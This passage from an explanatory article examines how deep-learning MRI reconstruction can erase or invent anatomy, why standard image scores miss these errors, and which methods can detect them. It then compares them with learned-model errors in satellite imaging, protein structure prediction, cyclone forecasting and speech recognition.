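These factors are measured in different ways. The fastMRI factors compare the number of measured lines with the number in a complete scan. The prostate factors compare scan time with that of the hospital's standard sequence, which may already skip lines. If the standard sequence measures half the lines and a product halves the time again by skipping more, the product is working at 4× although the scan time is only halved. A factor of 50 in a heart scan is not comparable to 50× in a single knee image, because a heart scan records the same slice repeatedly as the heart beats,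 and other frames can supply some of what is missing from one.

Some products shorten scans without skipping additional lines. Scanners often measure the same lines several times and average the results to reduce noise. A faster protocol can drop the repeats and use a network to reduce the noise instead. Haller describes noise reduction as the most common use of these tools. Dropping repeats does not enlarge the null space, but it makes faint lesions harder to distinguish from noise, so a network can still smooth them away.

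Hospitals can also use learned reconstruction to get finer detail instead of faster scans. In *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* (2026), it allowed pixels half as wide in some sequences, while the whole examination became only about 7% shorter, at 9 minutes 30 seconds. The network may therefore have a lot to fill in even when the examination is only slightly shorter.

### What clearance requires, and what rate can be stated

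Neither the FDA's 510(k) process nor the European CE mark sets a maximum number of hallucinations per scan. MRI products usually reach the US market through 510(k), in which the maker must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In Europe, they need a CE mark, by which the maker declares that the product meets EU safety and performance requirements. For a tool that works on k-space data, the scanner maker typically applies for clearance of a new "sequence" for the machine, according to Haller.

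The published research on cleared products does not fill this gap. Haller gathered 93 studies of commercial tools with FDA or CE certification, covering more than 12,000 patients. Of these studies, 87 rated visual image quality, but only 27 clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions; 29 did not, and 37 were unclear. Studies of independent software included this analysis much more often (82%) than studies of the scanner makers' own tools (22%).

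This evidence does not establish a general rate of hallucination per scan. Haller considers hallucinations "probably rare" at recommended accelerations but also calls them poorly investigated. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reviews 263 studies but does not estimate how often a reconstruction in clinical use erases a lesion. A useful rate would have to specify the product, the acceleration, the body part and the size of the lesion. Researchers would also need a trustworthy second scan of each patient, and differences between the two scans can come from movement or noise as well as from the network.

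Small studies leave a wide range of rates open even when they find no errors. If n independent scans contain no hallucination, the highest rate p still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 26 patients, p is about 11%. For 46, the median in the T2 prostate studies, it is about 6%, and for 306 it is 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 scans with no hallucinations, assuming readers would recognise any that occurred. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 8,000 patients with a hallucination among the 80 million whom GE HealthCare estimates have had scans with its product.

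## Why standard image scores miss false anatomy, and what can detect it

Nobody can state a general rate of false anatomy, partly because the most commonly reported scores barely change when it appears. PSNR and SSIM are averages over the whole image, so a small lesion has almost no effect on them. Other checks are designed to detect false or missing detail directly, but several require a full scan of the same patient, which a hospital doesn't have when it uses a fast scan.

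### What an erased lesion costs in decibels

PSNR is 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE), where M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. If a lesion occupies a fraction f of the volume, the mean squared error is a weighted average:

MSE = f · MSE_lesion + (1 − f) · MSE_background

Let r be the ratio of MSE_lesion to MSE_background. If a network reconstructs the lesion as well as everything else, r is 1 and the total is simply MSE_background. If it erases the lesion, r is larger and the total grows by a factor of 1 + f(r − 1). PSNR depends on the logarithm of the error, so it changes by

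|ΔPSNR| = 10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

Mai and colleagues apply this formula to a 100 mm³ lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain. The infarct is about 5.8 mm across, so a clinical scan can just resolve it. In a 1.4-litre brain, f is 100/1,400,000, or about 0.00007. They set r at 100, which makes the typical error inside the lesion ten times the error elsewhere. The factor is then 1.0071, and PSNR falls by about 0.03 dB. For a 500 mm³ infarct, the fall is 0.15 dB.

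These values come from a calculation that assumes a uniform error outside the lesion and a chosen value of r. Nobody measured either in a real reconstruction. The calculation shows that PSNR can miss an erased infarct, but not how often networks erase one. The exact choice of r matters little, because PSNR would fall by a full decibel only if r were about 3,600, meaning an error inside the lesion 60 times the error elsewhere.

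Papers usually report PSNR to two decimal places, so a drop of 0.03 dB could be visible, for example as a change from 34.52 to 34.49. Mai and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call it smaller than the precision at which papers report PSNR, but no reader would suspect a missing stroke from such a drop. The two best networks in the disease category of the heart-scan competition described earlier were 0.12 dB apart, four times as much.

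The result depends heavily on the region over which the error is averaged. If that region is a slab one twentieth the size of the brain that contains the same infarct, erasing the infarct lowers the score by 0.57 dB. If the region is the lesion alone, the score drops by the full 20 dB. A score restricted to lesions is therefore very sensitive, but computing it requires knowing where the lesions are.

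Squared error also ignores the direction of a mistake. Darkening a bright lesion until it disappears adds as much error as brightening an equal volume of healthy tissue by the same amount, although the first mistake hides a disease. Mai and colleagues suggest penalising lost lesion brightness more heavily than background error, which again requires a map of the lesions.

PSNR and SSIM also depend on the reference image. If the patient moved during the full scan, a reconstruction can score lower because it is sharper than its reference. The reference can also contain false lesions. Mai and colleagues cite evidence that a standard filter for susceptibility-weighted images, which are used to look for small bleeds, can create spots that look like such bleeds.

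### How seldom researchers compare scores with readers

Despite these weaknesses, a score could be useful if it agreed with radiologists in practice. Mai and colleagues searched seven databases in July 2026 and included 263 studies of brain MRI. Only 18 (6.8%) recorded both a fidelity score, such as PSNR or SSIM, and a reader assessment on the same data. None reported a rank correlation between a fidelity score and radiologists' diagnostic ratings of learned reconstructions. None used a model observer, a program that replaces a human reader in a defined detection task.

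The count of 18 is probably too low. The reviewers took most of their labels from titles, abstracts and index terms. By those labels, only 84 of the 263 studies reported a fidelity score, which the reviewers find implausible for this literature. They checked the labels for readers against the full texts but did not check the labels for scores, and they did not measure how consistently they had extracted either kind. They also could not obtain 81 candidate reports, which could matter because 52% of recent studies behind subscriptions included readers, compared with 15% of recent openly accessible ones. Their search terms did not include the names of model observers, so they may have missed studies that used these observers.

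Even so, the true share is unlikely to be high. The reviewers confirmed that 57 studies used human readers. If no others did, at most 22% of the reviewed studies could have compared readers' judgments with a score.

The studies most concerned about false anatomy did not use readers the most. Of 80 studies of generative methods, 31 recorded hallucination or instability as a problem, but only nine included a reader assessment. Public data are another obstacle, because none of the eleven public datasets the studies named was curated for acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. The fastMRI+ labels include lacunar infarcts, but they don't distinguish new from old, and they don't cover the diffusion-weighted images that radiologists use to tell the difference. So researchers cannot yet test the infarct example on the public raw data they normally use.

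### What each check needs

Most of the alternatives to a whole-image score give up something in return, usually the ability to work on a new patient.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Is a true image needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement-space map | Reconstruction, k-space data, sampling operator | Map of departures from the data | No |
| Null-space map | Reconstruction, full scan, sampling operator | Map of errors in the unmeasured part | Yes |
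| sFRC | Reconstruction, full scan | Boxes around suspicious patches | Yes |
| Repeated samples | k-space data, a method that varies its output | Map of the spread between outputs | No |
| Conformal interval | Reconstruction, calibration from earlier full scans | Range for each pixel or for a diagnostic score | Not for the new patient |
| Null-space pasting | Reconstruction, candidate detail, sampling operator, noise level | Whether the data could rule the detail in or out | No |
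| Detection task | Many images with known lesions | Share of lesions found | No, but the lesions must be known |
| Extra k-space lines | New measurements of the same patient | Test of what the reconstruction predicts | No |

The full scan stands in for the true image in these methods, with the limits already described.

### Hallucination maps

Bhadra and colleagues make one map from the measured part of a reconstruction and another from its null-space part. The measurement-space map is the measured part minus the image that the data alone determine. The null-space map is the reconstruction's null-space part minus the patient's true null-space part. When a method returns the wrong striped pattern in the four-pixel scan, the measurement-space map is zero everywhere and the null-space map contains the whole error.

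The null-space map leaves out any pixel where the reconstruction's own null-space part is zero. The flat grey image therefore contains no hallucination by this definition, although every pixel is wrong by ½. The map is meant to show what the prior added, so it can miss a lesion that disappeared because a method left the unmeasured part empty.

A raw map also contains harmless texture. To find coherent structures, Bhadra and colleagues blurred each map, kept the highest 5% of values, and discarded regions smaller than 100 pixels. Because the cut-off is relative, this procedure can flag regions even in an excellent reconstruction. The size limit could also exclude the infarct in the earlier example, which covers only about 26 pixels at a resolution of 1 mm.

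In Bhadra and colleagues' test on children's brains, the flagged regions typically had lower SSIM than the rest of the image, so the maps located real errors. But in one adult brain, a false structure appeared in the ordinary error map and not in the null-space map. They would not necessarily call it a hallucination, since noise or an inaccurate model of the scanner can also create false structures, but it could still mislead a radiologist.

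Computing the split is difficult for large scans, although faster approximations exist. Outside the laboratory, a bigger obstacle is the need for raw k-space data and coil sensitivities. Mai and colleagues point out that commercial scanners typically export only finished images, so an independent auditor cannot compute either map. With the raw data, an auditor could at least display the null-space part of a reconstruction without a full scan, which would show which features came from the prior but not whether they are correct. None of the 263 studies in the review included such a display.

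### Comparing patches with a full scan

A method that uses only finished images avoids the need for raw data. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, compare a reconstruction with a full scan one small patch at a time. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but the paper does not represent its policy. The method, scanning Fourier ring correlation, converts each pair of patches to spatial frequencies and calculates how well they agree at each distance q from the centre:

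FRC(q) = Σ f₁ f₂* / √(Σ|f₁|² · Σ|f₂|²)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the Fourier values of the two patches, the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate, and the sums run over the ring at distance q. The result is 1 if the patches have the same pattern at that scale. It usually falls towards the outer rings, where noise dominates. The method flags the patch if the result drops below a chosen level too close to the centre. The formula divides by the strength of both patches, so a uniform loss of contrast does not change the result. A patch that keeps its pattern at half the brightness would therefore pass.

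For MRI, Kc and colleagues chose the patch size and both thresholds by tuning them on one child's brain image until the flagged patches overlapped with Bhadra and colleagues' maps. They then tested the method on four other images from the same collection, using simulated single-coil scans and a U-Net trained on images of adults.

| Reconstruction | Flagged patches, out of 196 | Average PSNR |
|---|---|---|
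| Full scan, inverse transform | 2 (1%) | 30.54 dB |
| 2×, zero-filled | 22 (11%) | 29.23 dB |
| 3×, zero-filled | 60 (31%) | 27.67 dB |
| 3×, U-Net | 43 (22%) | 28.18 dB |
| 3×, total variation | 42 (21%) | 28.13 dB |

A flag means that a patch differs from the full scan, whatever the reason. Kc and colleagues call the share of flagged patches a hallucination rate, but the zero-filled image at 3× had the most flagged patches, and zero-filling uses no prior that could invent anatomy. The U-Net removed some of these differences at 3×, but still had about twice as many flagged patches as the zero-filled image at 2×.

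The researchers reviewed the flagged patches with a medical officer, and the great majority contained some anomaly. In one U-Net image, these included thickened grey matter with a lost groove, dark bands crossing into the grey matter, and a missing dark spot. This is good evidence that the flags usually mark real errors, although the researchers acknowledge that some applications might tolerate the loss of such small features. They did not report how many patches the officer confirmed or measure how many errors the method missed. The method did miss some, including distorted grooves that the null-space map also missed.

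In a CT task in the same paper, one adversarial network had a higher average PSNR than another (39.9 against 36.7 dB) and a higher SSIM, but the detector flagged more of its patches (502 against 451 out of 12,032). Some of the extra flags may have been false alarms. Kc and colleagues also calculated SSIM and squared error patch by patch, but even then found no pattern that separated hallucinated patches from the rest.

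### Why low uncertainty does not show that a detail is real

A check for a new patient has to work without the full scan. Çukur and colleagues suggest giving radiologists a map of uncertainty or possible hallucinations with each image, since it may be impossible to prevent hallucinations entirely. A common way to make an uncertainty map is to reconstruct the same data many times and calculate how much each pixel varies.

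The spread measures how much the outputs disagree with each other, which is only part of their error. For a true value x and random outputs z with average z̄,

E(z − x)² = E(z − z̄)² + (z̄ − x)²

The first term on the right can be calculated from repeated samples, but the second requires the true image. An ideal sampler draws the traceless lesion from the earlier example in 5% of its outputs. For a patient who has that lesion, the spread is 0.0475 and the expected squared error is 0.95, so the spread accounts for only a twentieth of the error. If the training data contained no such lesions, the sampler may never draw one, in which case the spread is zero and the squared error is 1.

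This is why Mai and colleagues warn that the variance can be low where a network has removed a lesion. Iagaru and colleagues' theorem on unavoidable hallucinations leads to the same conclusion. It also covers realistic, data-consistent samples that lie close together, so close agreement between samples can be a reason for concern.

High uncertainty is easier to interpret but still ambiguous, because it may come from a missing measurement, ordinary noise or an unfamiliar texture. It shows where to look more closely, but the structure there may well be real.

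### Conformal intervals and their guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces an uncalibrated spread with an interval that has a statistical guarantee. In the simplest version, researchers take 99 earlier patients with full scans, record the size of a method's error on each, and take the 90th smallest error. An interval that extends this far on either side of the prediction will contain the true value for a new patient with at least 90% probability, provided the new patient comes from the same population.

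Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, adapted this idea to individual pixels. Two additional U-Nets take a variational network's finished image and predict a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each pixel. Training penalises limits that are too narrow or too wide. The researchers then use separate scans to find the smallest factor λ for which the intervals

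[x̂ − λ(x̂ − l), x̂ + λ(u − x̂)]

contain a chosen share of the true pixel values. For brains, λ rose from 1.31 at 2× acceleration to 1.87 at 10×, so the uncalibrated intervals were too narrow and became less reliable as the network had more to fill in.

The uncertainty maps resembled maps of the real errors. After the researchers blurred both, the average correlation between them was 0.91 for brains at 4× and 0.80 for knees. A simpler method that predicts the size of the error directly reached 0.69 for brains. Without blurring, the uncertainty maps' correlation for brains fell to 0.39, largely because of noise in individual pixels. The maps often showed high uncertainty around lesions, and when the researchers inserted an artificial bright lesion at 6×, the uncertainty rose there. It stayed low, as it should, around a meniscal tear that the network had reconstructed well.

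However, the guarantee applies only to an average over pixels. With 90% coverage of a 320 × 320 image, about 10,000 pixels may lie outside their intervals. All 100 pixels of a small lesion could be among them without violating the guarantee.

The design also limits how much uncertainty the map can show. Before calibration, each limit can differ from the reconstructed brightness by at most that brightness. If a network erases a bright spot and leaves a value of 0.1, the calibrated upper limit at 4× cannot exceed 0.1 + 1.54 × 0.1, or about 0.25. A true value of 0.8 would be far outside the interval. If the network leaves a value of zero, the interval has no width.

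The two U-Nets receive only the finished image, so two patients with the same reconstruction get the same uncertainty map, even if only one has a cyst. Giannakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unreliable when the reconstruction network is confidently wrong.

Another approach estimates the uncertainty of a diagnosis rather than of each pixel. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) constructs an interval for the output a classifier would give on the true image. Suppose a classifier estimates a 30% probability of a tear from a fast knee scan. An interval from 25% to 35% means a full scan would probably not change the estimate much, while an interval from 5% to 90% means the fast scan is of little use for this diagnosis.

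This is closer to what a doctor needs, but the guarantee covers only the classifier's output, and the classifier may be wrong about the tear even with a perfect image. The guarantee also holds only on average across all patients, so if 5% of them have a rare lesion, a 90% guarantee can hold even if the interval is wrong for every patient with the lesion. According to the paper, the method still needs rigorous clinical studies to tune and validate it.

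### Testing one suspicious detail

When a radiologist doubts a detail in a reconstruction, such as a small cyst, researchers can test whether the same data could have come from a patient without it. They remove the cyst from the image and adjust the edit until the simulated measurements match those from the original image to within the noise. If the edited image still looks like a real brain, the data are not enough to establish that the cyst exists. To test for an erased cyst, they paste one in instead, as in the fastMRI experiments described earlier.

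Iagaru and colleagues' equivalence theorem provides another test of the reconstruction method. Researchers simulate noisy measurements from the image with the cyst and reconstruct images from them. If the data are ambiguous about the cyst, very accurate recovery under all the relevant noise is a warning sign because of the detail transfer described earlier.

Neither test needs a true image, but both need the sampling operator, a noise level and a judgement about what looks realistic. They also need a candidate detail to test, so they cannot find an erased lesion that nobody suspects. A positive result means the data are ambiguous about the detail, which may still be real.

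### Asking an observer to find a lesion

Detection tasks measure whether an image still serves its medical purpose. In a two-alternative forced-choice test, an observer sees two images and must pick the one that contains a known signal, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Herman, Roca and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks*, used this test with a small blurred disk in images from a U-Net. The human observers' results supported 2× undersampling, while SSIM and normalised root-mean-square error both supported 3×. Both scores therefore overestimated how much data the scan could omit without hiding the disk.

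A model observer makes such tests cheaper. The Hotelling observer, a standard choice, adds up the pixel values with weights chosen to separate images with the signal from images without it. Its performance depends on

d′² = Δsᵀ K⁻¹ Δs

where Δs is the average difference that the signal makes to the image and K describes how pixels vary together in images of the same kind. If the observer's sums follow a Gaussian distribution, a d′ of 1 gives 76% correct answers in the forced-choice test and a d′ of 2 gives 92%. A reconstruction that smooths away the signal reduces Δs, and one that adds confusing texture increases K. Either change lowers d′, even if the average score over the image improves.

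Researchers have used such observers for accelerated MRI, although none of the 263 brain studies did. *Modeling human observer detection in undersampled magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reconstruction* (2022) used one to predict how well people detect a small signal in images reconstructed with total variation and wavelet priors. The same group had earlier used a Hotelling observer and found that such priors improved detection only slightly. In their prostate study, van Lohuizen and colleagues used a trained detection network as the observer and found that a U-Net raised SSIM but did not significantly improve detection.

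The observer has to resemble the radiologist, and agreement in the prostate study was weak at 4×. The signal also has to resemble real disease, since a network may reconstruct a blurred disk quite differently from an infarct. Kc and colleagues also object that hallucinations are varied and unpredictable, so a test for one kind of signal reveals little about others. A detection task therefore works best for a specific question, such as whether a 4× protocol preserves infarcts of 100 mm³.

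### Measuring more of k-space

Uncertainty maps, repeated samples and pasted details use only the existing data and the prior. If the data are ambiguous, only a new measurement can resolve the ambiguity. Iagaru and colleagues conclude from their theorem that avoiding these hallucinations requires shrinking the feasible sets (the sets of images that could have produced the same data), which means changing the scan or its noise.

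Let B be the operator for some k-space lines that the scan skipped. The values on those lines should be Bx if the detail is absent and Bx + Bx_det if it is present. If Bx_det is large compared with the noise, measuring the lines shows which is correct. In the four-pixel scan, the missing frequency has the value 2 for one striped image and −2 for the other, so a single measurement is enough to tell them apart.

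The traceless lesion shows how much a new measurement can add. Suppose a skipped k-space value would be 1 in patients with the lesion and 0 in patients without it, and measuring it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. A measured value of 1 is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely with the lesion as without it, so it raises the probability that the patient has the lesion from 5% to 99.4%. Without the measurement, the probability would stay at 5% however many samples a computer drew.

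The first reconstruction already predicts every skipped value, so a computer can check those predictions directly against the new data, without a full scan or a second reconstruction. Omitting the second reconstruction also avoids giving extra lines to a network that might do worse with them.

One extra line may not be enough to detect a small lesion. If the lesion's signal is spread evenly over 192 skipped lines, one line contains 1/192 of its energy and about 7% of its amplitude. Measuring 48 of the lines captures half the amplitude and takes about a minute and a half at two seconds per line. The patient must also still be in the scanner, in the same position, because movement would create other mismatches. Another type of scan can also serve as a check. Çukur and colleagues suggest reconstructing several contrasts together, which can make false features in any one of them less likely if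 features do not leak from one contrast into another.

Giannakopoulos and colleagues propose that scanners could measure additional lines when an uncertainty map shows a problem, but they have not yet developed a rule for when to do this. In their examples, the uncertainty for one healthy brain stayed below the highest value seen at 4× acceleration even at 10×, while two of three abnormal brains exceeded that value at 6×. A scanner that followed such a map could save time on easy cases, but it would not collect more data where the network was wrong and the map showed low uncertainty. To catch those errors, a hospital would also have to measure extra lines in some of the scans with low uncertainty.

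## Whether learned models in other sciences and in speech recognition fail the same way

When an MRI network leaves out a real cyst, four conditions hold. The measurements fit both a brain with the cyst and one without it. Patterns learned from earlier scans determine which one appears. The image looks like an ordinary brain. The omission barely changes the image's PSNR and SSIM. Learned models also sharpen satellite images, predict protein structures, forecast storms and transcribe speech, and we can use the same four conditions to judge how closely their errors resemble those in MRI.

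The hardest part is judging whether the input contains enough information to determine the answer. For a known linear operator, such as undersampling a scan or shrinking an image, researchers can calculate which details the operator removes completely. In other cases, they can look for a second method that gets the right answer from the same input. If they find one, the input contained enough information, and the fault lies in the first model or its training.

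| Case | Input leaves the answer open | Learned prior fills the gap | Output looks normal | Usual score misses the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI at high acceleration | For some details | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Satellite super-resolution | For some details | Yes | Often, but sometimes blurred | Yes |
| Drug or other small molecule in an altered protein | Mostly not | Yes | Sometimes, but some atoms overlap | Yes |
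| Cyclone stronger than any in the training data | Only partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speech recognition during silence | Mostly not | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only satellite super-resolution matches MRI reconstruction in every respect. In the other cases, researchers added nothing to the input and either corrected much of the error by changing the training or the model, or got the right answer by another method.

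### Buildings in satellite images

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the ground in red, green, blue and near-infrared light, with pixels 10 metres wide. Super-resolution models turn these images into finer ones. Iagaru and colleagues tested a diffusion model that produces pixels 2.5 metres wide, so each coarse pixel becomes 16 fine ones. The model computes 1,048,576 values from 65,536, so at least fifteen sixteenths of the fine image's dimensions lie in the null space.

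Suppose each coarse pixel is the average of its 16 fine ones. An intact roof with a uniform brightness of 0.6 and a damaged roof with half its pixels at 0.4 and half at 0.8 both give a coarse value of 0.6. If the house disappears and leaves bare ground at 0.2, the coarse value falls to 0.2. The coarse image can therefore show whether a house is there but not whether its roof is damaged.

Using the same pasting method as for the MRI cyst, the researchers replaced buildings in good condition with buildings that were not, and kept only the part of the change that the coarse image cannot show. The result still looked realistic, so no method can tell the buildings' condition from the coarse image alone. When they tried to remove a group of houses in the same way, the houses stayed in place and only became blurred. The coarse image does record that the houses are there, so any method that fits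 that image has to draw something similar.

Iagaru and colleagues also searched for ambiguity automatically in a larger test. The collection held only 179 pairs of images, too few to contain two different scenes with the same coarse version, so they cut the images into more than 160,000 patches, each 16 fine pixels wide. They found different patches that fit the same coarse data, which they had not managed with whole brain slices. The model's worst-case errors were often close to half the distance between such patches, the lowest error any method can guarantee. The researchers infer that the model tends to return an image near the middle of the possibilities and so avoids sharp detail. The U-Net in their MRI test seldom did this.

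The patch test ignores the surroundings, however. One alternative it found was farmland in the middle of a forest, which fits the coarse data but is unlikely. A model that uses the whole image can sometimes rule out such alternatives.

These errors come from missing detail, not distribution shift, because the researchers made the coarse images by shrinking the fine ones with a known formula. Real satellite images may differ from these simulated ones and so cause further errors. A small building, like a small lesion, hardly affects a whole-image score, because a house 10 metres square covers 0.006% of one of the model's output images.

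### Proteins with altered binding sites

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work as ligands, molecules that attach to a protein, often in a pocket called the binding site. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. The best known, AlphaFold 3, places about 81% of ligands in a standard benchmark within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured position. The previous best result was 38%.

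In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether co-folding predictions respond to the forces that hold a ligand in place. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed the 11 amino acids closest to the ATP in three ways and gave the altered proteins to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

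| Change to the binding site | Predictions by the four models | ATP bound in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | In or near the measured position | 61% |
| All 11 replaced by glycine, the smallest amino acid | Same binding position | 42% |
| All 11 replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky | Some movement, but still drawn to the old pocket | 0% |
| Each replaced by a dissimilar amino acid | Little change | 0% |

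The glycine result is weak evidence of an error, since ATP might well still bind there, but the other two results are much stronger evidence. In a wider test on 285 protein–ligand complexes, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position after each kind of change. Its confidence score was a poor guide to these errors. Among complexes with a score above 80 out of 100, 42–52% kept the original position despite the altered site, compared with 78% when the site was intact.

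The models received the altered sequence of amino acids, which was enough to determine that the ATP would leave, as a simulation of the altered protein showed. Masters and colleagues think the models fail because of how they use related proteins. Before making a prediction, most of the models search databases for similar sequences and known structures. After only 11 substitutions, the search probably returns the same matches as before, so most of the evidence still supports the original pocket. An MRI network makes a comparable error when it discards a feature that the scanner recorded.

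The altered proteins also differ from the natural ones in the training data, so distribution shift is part of the explanation. Memorising one particular complex cannot be the whole explanation, because the same failure occurred when the researchers repeated the test with MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a complex that was not in any model's training data. Three of the four models placed the inhibitor correctly in the natural protein and kept it there after every alteration.

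Some of the wrong structures had overlapping atoms, which a simple program can detect, but others had no obvious flaw. The usual benchmark would not reveal either kind of error, because it contains natural complexes, in which the familiar pocket is the right answer.

Changing the ligand gave less uniform results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to a glucose molecule that binds to another enzyme. In simulation, the molecule stayed bound 91% of the time with no methyl groups, 81% with one and 6% with two. Boltz-1 kept it near its original site even after all the additions, while Chai-1 moved it out after the first. The researchers treat Chai-1's response as the expected one, but in their simulation the molecule still stayed bound most of the time with one methyl group.

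*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) supports the concern about unfamiliar complexes. It found that accuracy depends strongly on similarity to the training data, whichever measure of success is used. When a prediction failed, the model had either not generated the correct position or had generated it but ranked another one higher. Generating more candidates could help only in the first case.

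An inaccurate predicted structure can still be useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier experience with AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure without its ligand. In tests on known complexes, AlphaFold 2 structures gave less accurate ligand positions than experimental structures did. But when researchers searched for new ligands, they found about as many with AlphaFold 2 structures as with experimental ones, and the ligands were of similar quality.

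Disordered regions of a protein raise a different problem. They have no fixed shape, but a model that returns one set of coordinates has to give them one. A neat helix there would be invented, and more information about the protein would not reveal a single correct shape. AlphaFold 2 and its successors give each part of a structure a confidence score, called pLDDT, which Masters and colleagues describe as useful for separating ordered regions from disordered ones. A user who ignores the score could mistake an invented helix for a prediction as reliable as the rest.

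### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Learned weather models predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state, then use that prediction as the starting point for the next step. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how one such model, FourCastNet, handles storms stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

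The researchers trained the model on ERA5, a global record of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre, measured in hectopascals (hPa), is lower. They made five versions of the training data and trained five models on each, with different random starting weights.

| Training data, 1979–2015 | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
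|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% removed, all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| The 25% with tropical pressure below 988 hPa removed, roughly Categories 3–5 | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed only in the western Pacific | Many in that basin fell well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed only in the North Atlantic | Many in that basin fell well below 970 hPa |

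The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the training data, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, they forecast a moderate storm. A few forecasts for other storms reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

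Distribution shift explains this failure almost completely. All the models received the same starting data, and those trained on the complete record used it to make fairly good forecasts. Training without a random quarter of the record did little harm, so a smaller training set was not the cause.

MRI networks did much better on unfamiliar lesions in Lin and Heckel's test, where the measurements contained much of the lesion's signal. A weather model receives no measurements from the days it predicts, so nothing corrects its forecast if the predicted storm drifts back towards the strength of storms in its training data.

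The models could learn from strong cyclones in another ocean, even though location is implicit in their input. Learning from storms with similar pressure was not enough. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these draw their energy from a different process and have different wind patterns. *3DTCR* (2026) trained a model on western Pacific cyclones to add detail to the core of a coarse forecast, then applied it unchanged to one storm in the eastern Pacific and one in the Atlantic. The model produced a compact, stronger core in both, but two storms are too few to show how accurate such cores usually are.

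The starting data may also not fully determine a forecast. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model's gradients to search for changes to the conditions before Hurricane Fiona in 2022. The real storm moved north over the Atlantic. With small changes, the simulated storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and reached a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Since the changes came from a deliberate search, they do not show how often ordinary measurement errors have such an effect.

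A physical check would not have exposed the bad forecasts. Above the layer of air nearest the surface, the winds and pressures in a cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, Sun and colleagues' forecasts violated this balance. But the models trained on the complete record did so about as much as those trained without strong cyclones, although their forecasts were far better.

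Global accuracy scores did not distinguish the models either, because cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in climate simulations (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*).

Chalumeau and colleagues also tested newer models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, on 178 cyclones. They compared them with IFS-ENS, the physics-based ensemble run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. One model, FGN, predicted storm positions better than IFS-ENS for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored, a large improvement over older methods. But FGN and another model, GenCast, still underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times. The relation between wind and pressure in their storms was close to that in the reference data, so a forecast that makes a storm too weak can look entirely natural.

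Part of this weakness may come from the training target, since ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Both models were trained further on a more accurate dataset, yet the intensities they predicted stayed closer to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove the cause. If the training target is the cause, the models correctly learned storms that were too weak in the data, and the error comes from neither missing input nor distribution shift.

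These results do not overturn Sun and colleagues' finding, because the newer test selected storms by strength and did not remove similar ones from the training data. Chalumeau and colleagues also report that a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found physics-based forecasts were better for record-breaking weather, which is the closest real equivalent to Sun and colleagues' controlled experiment.

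### Invented sentences in speech recognition

OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. It converts a recording into internal numerical values, then writes the transcript piece by piece, basing each piece partly on the text before it. During a pause, that text and the patterns learned in training can lead it to write words that nobody spoke.

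In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied Whisper's transcripts of speech from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), they tested more than 13,000 clips and found that about 1% of transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were nowhere in the audio. Of these fabricated passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence. In one example from *Careless Whisper*, a speaker mentioned a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. Speakers with longer silences were disproportionately affected.

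The researchers found no evidence of such inventions in smaller tests of competing services at the time, according to The Freelance's *Don't Whisper it*.

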